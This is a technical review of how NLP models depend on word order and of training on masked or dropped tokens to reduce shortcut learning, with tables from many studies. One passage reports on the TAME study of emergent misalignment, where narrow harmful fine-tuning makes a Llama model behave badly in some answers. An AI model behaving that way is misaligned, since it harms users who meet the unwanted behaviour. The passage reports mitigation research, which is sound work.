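The first measure ranges from 0 to 0.5, and a completely reversed text scores 0.5. The second is an F-score, which is 1 if all the pairs remain intact. The examples all start from the sentence "The scholar is typesetting."

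| Change | Result | Displacement | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words shuffled | scholar typesetting is The. | 0.29 | 0.92 |
| Groups of tokens shuffled | is typeThe schosetting lar. | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| Neighbouring characters swapped | heT cshlori sa typeesttnig. | 0.04 | 0.32 |

Clouâtre and colleagues altered GLUE items in about 50 ways and found that models' scores depended much more closely on the share of adjacent pairs preserved than on how far the text was displaced. This was true of several types of network, with and without pre-training. They conclude that models rely mostly on local structure and that earlier shuffling experiments had left it largely intact.

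Swapping characters also breaks familiar words into unfamiliar tokens, which alone could explain the drop. The researchers therefore included models that read individual characters, and the pattern remained. *Local Structure Matters Most in Most Languages* (2022) reports broadly the same trend in other languages, including when tokens are shuffled, which leaves each token intact and familiar. But most pairs of neighbouring characters lie inside words, so this measure mainly shows that models need intact words. Pham and colleagues' results are better evidence about the order of neighbouring words, since shuffling groups of three words did less harm than shuffling single words.

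### When the words alone mislead

Word order is often redundant. Given "chef", "chopped" and "onion", almost anyone would guess that the chef did the chopping. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order... except when it matters*, argue that experiments on ordinary sentences cannot show whether a model can use word order. They test sentences like "The onion chopped the chef", where that guess would be wrong.

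In one study, researchers trained a small classifier to tell subjects from objects using a noun's representation at each layer of BERT or GPT-2. The classifier was accurate from the first layer for nouns in their usual role, such as "chef" as a subject. For nouns in an unusual role, it was accurate only in later layers, after the model had combined information from the whole sentence. Most nouns appear in their usual role, so an average over all nouns would have hidden this difference.

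The researchers then swapped the subject and object of real sentences, so that both versions had the same words. In the later layers, the classifier usually identified the roles correctly in both versions. When the researchers randomly moved words by no more than two places, the classifier did no better than chance on nouns in unusual roles, so a word's approximate position was not enough to identify its role. These experiments show that the models represent grammatical order, but not that a model uses it when it answers an NLI item.

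Pre-training on shuffled words also lowers scores on benchmarks that depend more on such distinctions. In an example from Ravishankar and colleagues, "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", a reader must know who explained the theory to whom to work out who "he" is. On WinoGrande, a test of such pronouns with two options per item, shuffled pre-training reduced accuracy from 62.9% to 55.7%. That is an R of 44, compared with 93 on MNLI in the earlier study. On ReCoRD, a reading test, the F1 score fell from 73.5 to 61.1.

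WinoGrande and ReCoRD were filtered to remove items that simple cues could solve, which may be why order mattered more there. On two other tasks, one about cause and effect and one about reading several sentences, the average loss was only 1.75 points. A small loss after shuffling may therefore reflect the benchmark as much as the model.

### Ignoring order and restoring it

If a model gives the same answer after shuffling, it may have ignored word order, or it may have inferred the original order from the words. It is hard to tell which from accuracy alone. Inferring the order requires a good deal of grammatical knowledge that a bag-of-words model doesn't need.

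There is some evidence of partial restoration. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, RoBERTa more often gave the correct label when the shuffled words had typical neighbours, such as an article near a noun, but the older networks did not show this pattern. RoBERTa also correctly labelled 66% of the versions that kept hardly any of the original word pairs, so neighbours explain only part of its success.

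A model cannot always recover the original order of shuffled words. Sinha and colleagues point out in their pre-training study that a model could at best infer the most likely order, whereas a sentence's meaning depends on its actual order. "The onion chopped the chef" and "The chef chopped the onion" become the same set of words after a thorough shuffle. A model that restored the more likely sentence would misread the other one, as a bag-of-words model might.

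A more direct test is to ask a model to reconstruct the original text from a scrambled version. *Language Re-generation* (Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues, 2026) did this with versions of GPT-2 that had seen only scrambled English in pre-training, so they could not rely on earlier training on normal English. The researchers trained each model on 100,000 pairs of scrambled and original texts, then tested it on short texts from conversations, averaging about 12 words, and longer ones from books, averaging about 47.

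| Change to the text | Short, exactly restored | Long, exactly restored | Short, relations restored (F1) | Long, relations restored (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the text reversed | 29% | 52% | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Words shuffled within groups of three | 17% | 25% | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| All words shuffled | 23% | 1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |

A sentence can have the right meaning without matching the original word for word, so the last two columns show how many grammatical relations, such as which noun is the subject of which verb, matched the original. Longer texts were easier to restore when some local order remained, but almost impossible to restore after a full shuffle.

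The output for fully shuffled long texts looked more natural than the input but rarely matched the original. Its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) under another model was much lower than that of the scrambled text, but still about ten times that of normal English. Natural-looking output is therefore not evidence that a model has recovered the meaning. For example, early in its training, one model turned a lightly scrambled passage about Reggie looking for a man in Boston into one about Steve and a hotel.

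These small models are weak evidence of what a current language model can restore, because they started without any experience of normal English. Restoring scrambled letters within words is probably much easier than restoring a whole sentence. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) reports that scrambling letters rarely makes two words identical, and that the words affected, such as "form" and "from", are usually easy to tell apart in context.

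A model that can restore a shuffled text may not do so when it answers a question. Researchers could check, item by item, whether the model keeps its original answer more often when it can restore the sentence. If it keeps its answers just as often when it cannot, restoration would be an unlikely explanation.

### Shuffling whole sentences

The order of sentences seems to matter mainly over short distances. Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, measured how well Llama 3.1 8B predicted 30 tokens of text as it saw more of what came before. For each extension of the context, the gain per token is:

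gain = (perplexity with the shorter context − perplexity with the longer one) / number of tokens added

Barenholtz calculated this for the normal context and again for the same tokens in random order. The difference is the contribution of token order. Across ten collections of text and speech in seven languages, this contribution per token was roughly inversely proportional to distance, so context ten times as far away contributed about a tenth as much.

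Barenholtz also shuffled the order of sentences while keeping each one intact. This mattered mostly for nearby sentences and had almost no effect beyond about 100 tokens. At longer distances, nearly all of the benefit came from having intact sentences, whatever their order. A model can therefore use a distant sentence without information about its exact position in the text.

The comparison with randomly shuffled tokens probably overstates the importance of word order. Shuffling tokens breaks up longer words, and the model may also predict badly because the context is so unlike normal text. Sentence shuffling avoids the first problem and reduces the second, so its results are easier to interpret. However, they apply to predicting the next words, not to answering questions about the order of events in a story.

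### Shuffling a chain of reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, in steps that usually build on each other. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the order of these steps matters to OLMo 3.1 32B, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each model first solved problems from AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition), CodeElo (programming problems) and GPQA-Diamond (a graduate-level science test with four options per question). The researchers then altered each chain of reasoning and gave it back to the model that had written it.

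They asked the model for its answer in two ways. In free generation, the model could continue as it liked. In forced-answer mode, the prompt ended with words such as "Thus, the answer is", so the model had to answer at once. With complete chains, the two modes gave almost the same results. Without any chain, DeepSeek still solved 46.3% of the AIME problems in free generation but none in forced-answer mode, evidently because free generation let it solve the problems again. Free generation therefore confounds the test, since a good score after shuffling may come from new reasoning rather than from the damaged chain.

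The table shows accuracy in the forced-answer mode. For "lines", the researchers shuffled the lines but left each one intact, while for "words" and "tokens" they shuffled the words or tokens across the whole chain.

| | Complete | Lines | Words | Tokens | No chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, OLMo | 78.0% | 78.0% | 77.7% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| AIME, GPT-OSS | 91.3% | 90.9% | 62.2% | 3.3% | 4.0% |
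| AIME, DeepSeek | 88.7% | 89.7% | 89.7% | 16.3% | 0.0% |
| CodeElo, OLMo | 55.9% | 46.3% | 0.25% | 12.8% | 7.6% |
| CodeElo, GPT-OSS | 50.3% | 43.4% | 31.1% | 27.5% | 21.8% |
| CodeElo, DeepSeek | 63.5% | 61.0% | 27.2% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| GPQA, OLMo | 58.1% | 55.6% | 48.0% | 26.8% | 35.9% |
| GPQA, GPT-OSS | 71.2% | 71.2% | 55.6% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| GPQA, DeepSeek | 78.8% | 78.8% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 47.0% |

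On AIME, shuffling the lines made no real difference, and the models still scored 62% to 90% when all the words were in random order. On CodeElo, shuffling the lines lowered OLMo's score by 9.6 points, GPT-OSS's by 6.9 and DeepSeek's by 2.5. It also lowered OLMo's score on GPQA by 2.5 points. These results do not support the paper's introduction, which extends the abstract's claim of a drop of less than 0.5 points to all three models and benchmarks.

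Order matters more in programming because the answer is an ordered text. When the words in its chain were shuffled, OLMo solved only 0.25% of the CodeElo problems, fewer than without a chain. It may have copied pieces of scrambled code into its program. The forced-answer mode is also less strict for programming, since a model can still work out parts of the solution while it writes the program.

On GPQA, the models scored above the 25% expected from guessing even without a reasoning chain, so the benefit of a chain is better measured from the no-chain score. Chains with shuffled words preserved 42% to 71% of the complete chain's benefit.

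Chen and colleagues also report that OLMo tolerated shuffling about equally well before and after it was trained to follow instructions, and suggest that this tolerance comes from pre-training. The two versions did show similar tolerance for shuffled lines and words on AIME, but not for code. When the words within each line of the CodeElo chains were shuffled, the earlier version scored 35.0% and the later one 3.9%.

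### Reasoning or copying

A finished chain normally contains the answer, so a model might succeed on AIME by finding and copying it. In one chain printed in the paper, the correct answer, 70, appears seven times, and shuffling the words would not hide it. Chen and colleagues therefore masked parts of the chains from GPT-OSS on AIME, again in the forced-answer mode.

| What the model saw | Accuracy |
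|---|---|
| Complete chain | 91.3% |
| Letters masked | 96.0% |
| Answer masked | 73.3% |
| Answer and letters masked | 68.1% |
| Answer masked, question removed | 63.7% |
| Answer and letters masked, question removed | 18.8% |
| All digits masked | 0.0% |

The last result is not surprising, because every AIME answer is a whole number and masking all digits also masks the answer. A fairer comparison is with the 73.3% the model scored when only the answer was missing. The difference shows that the other numbers in the chain were very useful.

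Simple copying also can't fully explain the 73.3%, since there was no longer an answer to copy. But reaching that score may not require much reasoning. The printed chain contains the calculation "21+49 = 70", so with 70 masked, the model only has to add two numbers, and the placeholder shows where the result belongs. The model did need to know what the numbers were for, however, since it solved only 18.8% of the problems without the question, the letters or the answer.

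Chen and colleagues also tested whether the model just picks the most frequent candidate answer. They added the sentence "Thus answer: 123." up to three times as often as the true answer appeared, and accuracy on otherwise complete chains stayed at 91.3%. This is good evidence that the model doesn't choose by frequency. But no calculation led to 123, so the model could still be copying a number that follows from the calculations around it.

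Another control is harder to interpret. Replacing each word with one drawn at random, according to how often words occur in the reasoning, lowered accuracy on AIME to at most 3.3%. If the words came from a single long chain, this drop would be puzzling, because they would usually include the answer several times, much as a shuffled chain does. If they came from many chains together, the drop would make sense, but the control would mostly show that a model needs numbers from the right problem.

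The models in these experiments therefore do a mixture of copying and short final calculations. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments test how a model extracts an answer from existing reasoning. They suggest that models might one day write their steps in parallel, but a model that can read steps in any order may still need to write them one after another.

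## Training on text with words dropped or masked

Researchers also train models on damaged text, hoping that a model that cannot count on any single word will rely less on shortcuts. The basic procedure works like this:

1. Take a batch of labelled training items.
2. Drop or mask each word with probability δ, regardless of the label. Typical values are 10% and 15%.
3. Have the model predict the labels from the damaged text, and adjust it so that the original labels become more probable.
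4. Continue with other batches, making new random choices whenever an item comes up again.

Training minimises the average of −log p(y | T(x, r)) over all items and random choices r, where T(x, r) is the text x after those choices are applied. At test time, the model gets the complete text.

Keeping the original label after dropping or masking words assumes that the right answer stays the same. This is usually true when a long review loses a few words. But removing "not" from the bamboo-stick hypothesis changes the right answer, so keeping the label would train the model to give the wrong one.

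### What random dropping penalises

For logistic regression, a simple classifier for tasks with two labels, the effect of this training can be calculated. The classifier gives each word j a weight βⱼ. It multiplies the weight by the number of times the word occurs in item i, written xᵢⱼ, and adds up the results to get a score zᵢ. The probability of label 1 is pᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−zᵢ)), and dropping a word sets its count to zero. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, derived the effect as follows:

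1. Divide the counts of the surviving words by 1 − δ, so that the average score after dropping is still zᵢ.
2. The loss on an item is A(z) − yz, where y is 1 or 0 and A(z) = log(1 + e^z). Because the average score stays the same, so does the average of yz. The only change is in A, whose average goes up because A curves upwards. This increase is the penalty.
3. For small changes in the score, the increase is about half the curvature of A times the variance of the score. The curvature is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).
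4. Each word's contribution becomes 0 with probability δ and xᵢⱼβⱼ/(1 − δ) otherwise, so its variance is [δ/(1 − δ)] xᵢⱼ²βⱼ².

Putting these together gives:

penalty ≈ ½ Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) Σⱼ [δ/(1 − δ)] xᵢⱼ² βⱼ²

The penalty tends to make the classifier spread its weight over several cues instead of putting it all on one word. If two words always occur together, a weight of 4 on one of them contributes 4² = 16 to the inner sum, while a weight of 2 on each contributes only 8. But the formula does not include the correct label or anything else that depends on whether a word is relevant to the task, so the penalty will spread weight over two shortcuts as readily as over a shortcut and a meaningful word.

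The penalty on a strongly predictive shortcut may even be small, because pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is small when the classifier is confident. The table shows how much a word with a weight of 3 adds to the penalty in one item if half of all words are dropped.

| Probability of label 1 | Added penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.13 |
| 0.90 | 0.41 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Any, if the word is absent | 0 |

A rare word that makes the classifier confident whenever it occurs can therefore have a large weight with little penalty. Wager and colleagues present this as an advantage. They simulated data with 50 useful features, each present in only 4% of items, and 1,000 useless ones that were always present. On items with at least one useful feature, accuracy was 73% with dropping and 66% with an ordinary penalty on large weights. However, the phrase "nobody is" in NLI data is also such a feature, because it is rare and almost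 always a sign of contradiction. The approximation underestimates the penalty for very confident predictions, so the real reduction in the penalty is smaller than the table suggests.

### Deleting the most useful words

A more aggressive approach is to delete the words that the classifier needs most. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, had spam filters in mind, where a word such as "hurricane" may predict spam for a while and then disappear. They train a classifier for the worst case, in which an opponent deletes the K features of each item that contribute most to the correct answer. With labels of 1 and −1 and weights w, the loss is:

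max(0, 1 − y(w·x) + s)

Here s is the sum of the K largest contributions to the correct answer. Suppose three words contribute 3, 1 and 1. Deleting one at random leaves an average score of 3.3, while deleting the most important one leaves 2. If each word contributed about 1.7 instead, the score would be 3.3 whichever one was deleted. Training for the worst case therefore favours evenly spread weights more strongly than training on random deletions does.

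Globerson and Roweis compared a standard classifier with the worst-case classifier on artificial data with 20 features, one of which was much more informative than the others. As they deleted that feature from more of the test items, the standard classifier's error rose, while the worst-case classifier's error stayed roughly constant. On a public spam dataset, with only 50 training emails, the worst-case classifier also did better than the standard one on complete emails.

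The opponent targets whatever the classifier relies on most, which is often a shortcut but may also be the most meaningful word. The method prepares the classifier for missing cues, which are easier to handle than cues that start to indicate the wrong answer.

### Why a capable model keeps the shortcut

Random masking has a more basic limit for neural networks, which are much more flexible than logistic regression. If the masks are visible, a network can distinguish complete text from masked text and treat the two differently. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) notes that training with missing features teaches a model to recognise a placeholder as a missing value. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) treats a model's predictions under each pattern of masks as a separate function.

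A model with no limits on what it can learn can therefore minimise the loss for each mask pattern separately. Since the masks are random, its best prediction for any pattern is the probability of the label given the visible words. When nothing is masked, this is p(y | x), which the model would also have learned from ordinary training.

An invented example shows what this means for a shortcut. Half of a set of film reviews are positive and half negative. The director's name points to the right label in 90% of them, because some directors mostly get good reviews, and the wording of the review does so in 80%. For a given label, whether one cue is right is independent of the other. Out of 100 reviews, on average:

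| | Wording right | Wording wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Name right | 72 | 18 |
| Name wrong | 8 | 2 |

The name and the wording conflict in 26 reviews, and the name is right in 18 of those (69%). The best predictor therefore always follows the name and is right 90% of the time. A predictor trained with random masking learns to follow the wording when the name is hidden, but it still follows the name when both are visible. If the name becomes right only 10% of the time, for instance because the new reviews cover each director's worst films, the predictor's accuracy also falls to 10%.

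| Training | Ordinary test | Test with the name right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Complete reviews | 90% | 10% |
| Random masking | 90% | 10% |
| Worst-case deletion of one cue | 85% | 45% |
| Name always removed, also at test time | 80% | 80% |

The third row shows a classifier with one weight for each cue, trained with Globerson and Roweis's loss. It learns equal weights, so it guesses whenever the cues conflict. Removing the name lowers the score by 10 points on the ordinary test and raises it by 70 on the other test. Removal helps whenever the name's reliability falls below 80%, but it requires knowing that the name is the shortcut.

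Replacing words at random, instead of masking them, prevents the model from distinguishing original words from replacements. This makes every cue less reliable but doesn't change how the cues are ranked by reliability. If each cue has a 15% chance of being replaced with a random one, the name indicates the right answer 84% of the time and the wording 75.5%, so the best predictor still follows the name.

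### What can still help

Real models do not reach this ideal solution, partly because they may rarely get complete text in training. At a masking rate of 10%, about 12% of 20-word texts remain complete, but at 50% only about one in a million does. When complete texts are this rare, the model's answers on them depend on how it generalises from text with missing words.

Limited capacity can also matter, because a model that cannot learn a separate rule for each pattern of masks has to compromise. A logistic regression does not have to compromise in the film example, since weights of 2.2 for the name and 1.4 for the wording give the right probability for every pattern. But suppose the review expresses its verdict in two words that always agree, such as "dull" and "tedious". The right weight is then 1.4 for a word that is visible without the other, but 0.7 for each word when both are visible.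 The more words are masked in training, the closer the compromise comes to 1.4. Above a masking rate of roughly 70%, the two words together outweigh the name, and the classifier follows the wording even on complete reviews. At the usual rates of 10% or 15%, it still follows the name. Masking would also increase the weight of a shortcut that is repeated throughout a text, such as a formal style, in the same way.

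*Out of Spuriousity* (2024) gives a toy example of limiting a neural network's capacity by removing a random half of its weights. When trained and tested this way, the network depended less on a misleading feature than the full network did. However, the example removed weights rather than words, and its data had only two input features.

Masking can also change what a model learns first. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves for one simple setting that the standard training algorithm favours the shortcut. Once a shortcut gives the right answer for most items, the model has few errors left to learn anything harder from. Hiding the shortcut some of the time creates new errors. *MaskTune* (2022) applies this idea after ordinary training by masking the features the model relies on, then training the model for one more pass through the data. This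 may teach a model to use other features, but it doesn't determine which feature the model will follow when they conflict.

A consistency loss addresses that problem more directly. It penalises a model for giving different predictions on the complete and masked versions of the same text:

loss = −log p(y | x) + λ D(p(· | x), p(· | masked x))

D measures the difference between the two predictions, and λ sets its weight in the loss. The choice of words to mask affects what the model learns to ignore. In the film example, if only the name is ever masked and λ is very large, the model has to ignore the name to give the same prediction with and without it, and it then scores 80% on both tests. If only the wording is ever masked, the model ignores the wording instead and scores 90% and 10% on the two tests. Masking both at random doesn't favor either one, and if λ is too large, the model will ignore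 both.

### HiddenCut and tests for shortcuts

There is some evidence that *HiddenCut* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2021), an early method with a consistency loss, reduces shortcut use. It removes information inside the model instead of from the text. In every layer of RoBERTa, it erases the representations of a run of neighbouring tokens, about 10% of the text, because a model can easily infer a single missing token from its neighbours. The run starts at one of the tokens that receive the most attention in that layer. The training loss combines the label losses on complete and damaged items with a penalty for differences between the model's predictions on the two versions.

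They compared this with ordinary training and with Span Cutoff, which removes a run of tokens from the input. The first row below shows the average score on eight GLUE tasks. The other rows show scores on tests where common shortcuts tend to fail, and no model was trained on those tests.

| | Ordinary training | Span Cutoff | HiddenCut |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE average | 86.3 | 87.3 | 87.8 |
| Film reviews minimally edited by researchers | 84.6% | 85.5% | 87.8% |
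| Film reviews minimally edited by crowd workers | 88.4% | 89.2% | 90.4% |
| PAWS | 38.4% | 38.8% | 41.5% |
| HANS | 67.8% | 68.4% | 71.2% |
| ANLI, first round | 31.2% | 31.1% | 32.8% |

Span Cutoff improved the GLUE average by one point but the PAWS and HANS scores by only 0.4 and 0.6, so better ordinary accuracy did little to protect against the word-overlap shortcut. HiddenCut gained about three points on both PAWS and HANS, but its PAWS score is still below the 50% expected from guessing, and its ANLI score is no better than chance.

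Chen and colleagues also give an example in which ordinary RoBERTa and the HiddenCut model both label "I would rate 8 stars out of 10" as positive. When "10" is changed to "20", ordinary RoBERTa still labels the sentence positive, but the HiddenCut model labels it negative. A model that no longer relies on "8 stars" alone should do this, but they chose the example themselves.

It is unclear which part of the method helped. Choosing the erased tokens by attention worked slightly better than choosing them at random on the film reviews in GLUE (95.8% versus 95.4%), but the researchers compared the two only on ordinary test items. They also did not report results without the consistency loss.

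### Better ordinary performance

Most recent studies of random masking don't measure shortcut use. *Token Masking Improves Transformer-Based Text Classification* (Xu, Bowen and Taheri, 2025) tests the effect of masking random tokens while training three small models on text that mixes two languages. The models had to identify the language of each word or the sentiment of a sentence. The table shows F1 scores (×100) without masking and with 10% of tokens masked in training.

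| | Language, Spanish–English | Language, Nepali–English | Sentiment, Spanish–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 96.9 → 97.1 | 73.9 → 75.9 | 51.0 → 52.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 93.6 → 93.9 | 81.9 → 81.9 | 49.2 → 54.0 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 95.0 → 95.2 | 80.2 → 82.4 | 52.0 → 53.2 |

Two of the three models in the Nepali column, all trained only on Spanish and English, generalised better to a new language pair after masking. This gain is consistent with Xu and colleagues' suggestion that masking made the models depend less on particular Spanish words. However, the study includes no test in which a known cue points to the wrong answer.

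Higher masking rates often hurt performance. With half the tokens masked, TinyLlama's sentiment score fell to 43.1, though mBERT's rose to 53.3. Part-of-speech tagging got steadily worse as the rate increased, which makes sense because a word's tag depends heavily on the word itself.

In pre-training, researchers use masking mainly to prevent overfitting. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 150 million parameters for many passes over the same 75 million tokens of web text. The model always predicted the original next token, but some of its input tokens were masked or replaced with random ones. The loss in the table is the average of −log p on new, unaltered text, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token, so lower is better.

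| Change to the input | Lowest loss | Pass through the data at which it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| 15% of tokens masked | 3.910 | 28 |
| 30% masked | 3.923 | 40 |
| 5% replaced | 3.912 | 20 |
| 15% replaced | 3.841 | 28 |
| 30% replaced | 3.865 | 44 |

The improvement from 4.015 to 3.841 means the model typically gave the correct token about 19% more probability. Random replacement probably works better than masking because the model has to work out from context which tokens are wrong, while masking shows where information is missing. After a final stage of training, replacing 15% of tokens raised the average score on five benchmarks from 41.0% to 42.5%. Chen and colleagues consider these scores noisy for such a small model and treat them only as supporting evidence.

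None of this shows that the model relies less on shortcuts. Lower loss on new text means that the model memorised less of its training text. But a cue such as "nobody" as a sign of contradiction is a real regularity that also holds in new text from the same source, so a model that overfits less may learn it better.

In *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) choose which tokens to mask by how predictable they are. When they repeatedly trained a model on 100 million tokens of mathematical text, its accuracy on mathematics problems peaked after about 50 passes and then fell. The loss on predictable tokens stayed close to zero, while the loss on unpredictable ones rose again. Their method therefore masks only tokens from the more predictable half. The masking rate starts very low and increases around when ordinary training would begin to overfit. For models with 0.6 to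 8 billion parameters, they report better results in mathematics and programming than with several standard regularisers.

However, a token's predictability is a poor guide to whether it is a shortcut. Predictability measures how easily a model can guess the token from its context, whereas a shortcut is a cue that helps predict the label. A director's name may be hard to guess but still predict the rating very well.

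Training on a corruption can also make a model robust to that corruption alone. Language models normally split each word into tokens in only one way. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* that splitting test words at random reduced the accuracy of a Llama model with about a billion parameters by 29.8%. After fine-tuning on randomly split words, the model's accuracy barely fell on such text and was as good as before on normal text. The model could gain this robustness without giving up any shortcut, because random splitting leaves every word in place.

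### Finding suspect words

Random masking does not single out shortcuts, so several methods try to find them first. *TAME* (2026) shows how much the choice of tokens can matter, although it studies a different problem, emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. After such training, a Llama model behaved badly in 8.6% of its answers. Ignoring a random 40% of the training signal left the rate at 8.0%, while ignoring the 40% that scored highest for contributing to the behaviour reduced it to 0.4%. This method keeps the tokens in the text and only stops the model from learning to produce them, so the result supports targeting in general but not any particular way of masking inputs.

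Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, look for shortcut words in three steps:

1. **Importance.** Find the words that get the most attention when a trained BERT model makes its predictions. For film reviews, these might include both "good" and "Spielberg".
2. **Comparison across datasets.** Repeat this with another kind of review and keep the words that are important in only one of them. "Good" is also important in restaurant reviews, so it drops out, while "Spielberg" remains.
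3. **Synonyms.** Replace each remaining word with words of similar meaning and keep it only if accuracy changes noticeably. This is meant to spare words such as "delicious", which really do express an opinion but only about certain things.

In one kitchen review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the model's answer from negative to positive. To check the results, the researchers asked crowd workers whether each suspect word determined the sentiment of sample sentences. The table shows the share of the top 50 suspect words that the workers judged to be shortcuts.

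| | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp reviews | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Kitchen products | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The search was very accurate for kitchen products, where most of the suspected words were names of brands or utensils. For film reviews, two thirds of the final suspected words were not shortcuts, so masking them all would have removed a lot of meaning. To avoid this, the researchers masked only words that the crowd workers had confirmed as shortcuts.

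A list of words also misses shortcuts such as length or the overlap between two sentences. *UNMASK* (2026) has a language model read training items without their labels and propose patterns that should not matter to the task. For each pattern, the model writes a small rule that a program can check on any text. These rules can describe single words, structure and relations between parts of a text.

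### Masking the suspects

Wang and colleagues masked the confirmed shortcuts and retrained the model, without a consistency loss. The benefits were small. Accuracy on film reviews rose from 71.5% to 72.8% for a model trained on reviews of kitchen products, and from 73.1% to 74.1% for one trained on reviews of electronics. Accuracy on electronics reviews fell from 84.3% to 84.1% for a model trained on film reviews.

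They also tested the kitchen model on reviews that contained shortcut words. The new model correctly labelled about a quarter of those that the original model had got wrong. But accuracy on all the reviews with shortcut words stayed at 99.15%, so the new model must have made about as many new mistakes as it corrected.

Another experiment used short biographies of surgeons and other physicians. In the training data, most surgeons were men and most of the other physicians were women, so words such as "she" and "Mr" were shortcuts. The search ranked nine of twelve such words among its 50 most likely shortcuts.

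| Gendered words masked | Men | Women | Gap | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 94.0% | 99.5% | 5.5 | 97.5% |
| At test time | 92.3% | 96.4% | 4.1 | 94.8% |
| In training | 93.3% | 92.4% | 0.9 | 92.7% |
| Both | 94.5% | 99.1% | 4.6 | 97.3% |

Wang and colleagues describe the model in the third row as fairer because the gap fell from 5.5 points to 0.9, but accuracy also fell, by 7 points for women and slightly for men. The loss may come partly from unfamiliar input, since the test text contained gendered words that the model had never seen in training. When these words were masked in both training and testing, accuracy was almost the same as with no masking, so the rest of the text evidently contained enough information, which may include other signs of gender. The figures also group all the women together and all the men together. Accuracy for female surgeons and male physicians would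 be a better test of the shortcut, because it would mislead the model about them.

### Penalising a change in the prediction

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, combine targeted masking with a consistency loss. Their method has four steps:

1. Train BERT normally, then use integrated gradients to find the three tokens in each item that contribute most to the correct label.
2. Train a small classifier to predict the label from those three tokens alone. The more confident it is, the more the item counts as a shortcut item. The confidence, measured by the variance of the predicted probabilities, is rescaled so that it runs from 0 to 1 within each batch.
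3. Train a new BERT model. Each time an item comes up, use its value from step 2 as the probability of masking the three tokens. The researchers call this soft masking. In hard masking, the tokens are always masked.
4. Add the label loss on the complete text to λ times the difference between the predictions on the complete and masked text. λ is 1.5 or 3, depending on the task.

They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p and q are the two predictions and m is their average, it is:

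JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)

The sums run over the possible labels, and the result is zero when the predictions are identical. The tests included FEVER, in which a model decides whether evidence supports a claim, and two altered versions of FEVER designed to defeat shortcuts. The "hard" MNLI items are those that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong.

| | Ordinary BERT | Hard masking | Soft masking |
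|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.5% | 83.9% | 84.5% |
| MNLI, hard items | 77.0% | 78.0% | 78.8% |
| HANS | 62.4% | 67.4% | 68.6% |
| FEVER | 85.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% |
| FEVER, altered version 1 | 55.1% | 55.1% | 59.2% |
| FEVER, altered version 2 | 63.1% | 64.9% | 66.4% |
| QQP | 91.0% | 90.3% | 90.7% |
| PAWS | 33.5% | 41.2% | 41.8% |

Scores rose by 6 points on HANS and 8 on PAWS with almost no change on the ordinary tests, which is better evidence of reduced shortcut use than a lower loss. The evidence is still incomplete because PAWS accuracy remains below 50% and the paper gives only an average for HANS, which could rise just because a model answers "entailment" less often.

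The measure of shortcuts in step 2 may also be unreliable. The small classifier labelled 97% of MNLI items correctly from three tokens, whereas classifiers given whole hypotheses manage only about 55%. Three tokens can hardly contain that much information, so the classifier probably received BERT's internal representations of them, which also reflect the rest of the text. The items came from MNLI's training set, whose labels BERT may have memorised, and step 1 had used the correct label to choose the tokens. High confidence may therefore mean only that an item was easy for BERT. Because of the rescaling, even a batch without shortcuts would contain an item whose top tokens are certain to be masked.

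Li and colleagues also report that the loss falls more slowly during training with their method, which they take as a sign that the model relies less on shortcuts. However, any regulariser that makes training harder could slow the fall in loss.

### When a masked word carries meaning

The words that most influence a prediction are often the ones the model should rely on. Li and colleagues give the example "The movie I saw last night is so excellent". If "excellent" is masked, the rest of the sentence doesn't show whether the review is positive, so a sensible prediction is 50%. The consistency loss then pulls the prediction for the complete sentence towards 50%. If the prediction for the masked sentence stays at 50%, the combined loss is lowest when the model gives the complete sentence a 91% probability of being positive with λ = 1.5, and 81% with λ = 3, instead of nearly 100%.

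The answer is still correct, but the model now relies less on a meaningful word. If a shortcut in the same review favors the opposite answer, the shortcut is more likely to determine the model's prediction. The model can also reduce the loss by raising its prediction for the masked text, for example by learning that people who mention "last night" tend to like the film. That would replace the meaningful word with a new shortcut.

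Soft masking is meant to prevent this by masking less often when an item contains no shortcut. It is unlikely to protect "excellent", though, because a classifier given only this word will be very confident that the review is positive. Soft masking may get better results simply because it masks fewer words. Wang and colleagues' comparison across datasets would probably spare "excellent", because the word is important in every kind of review.

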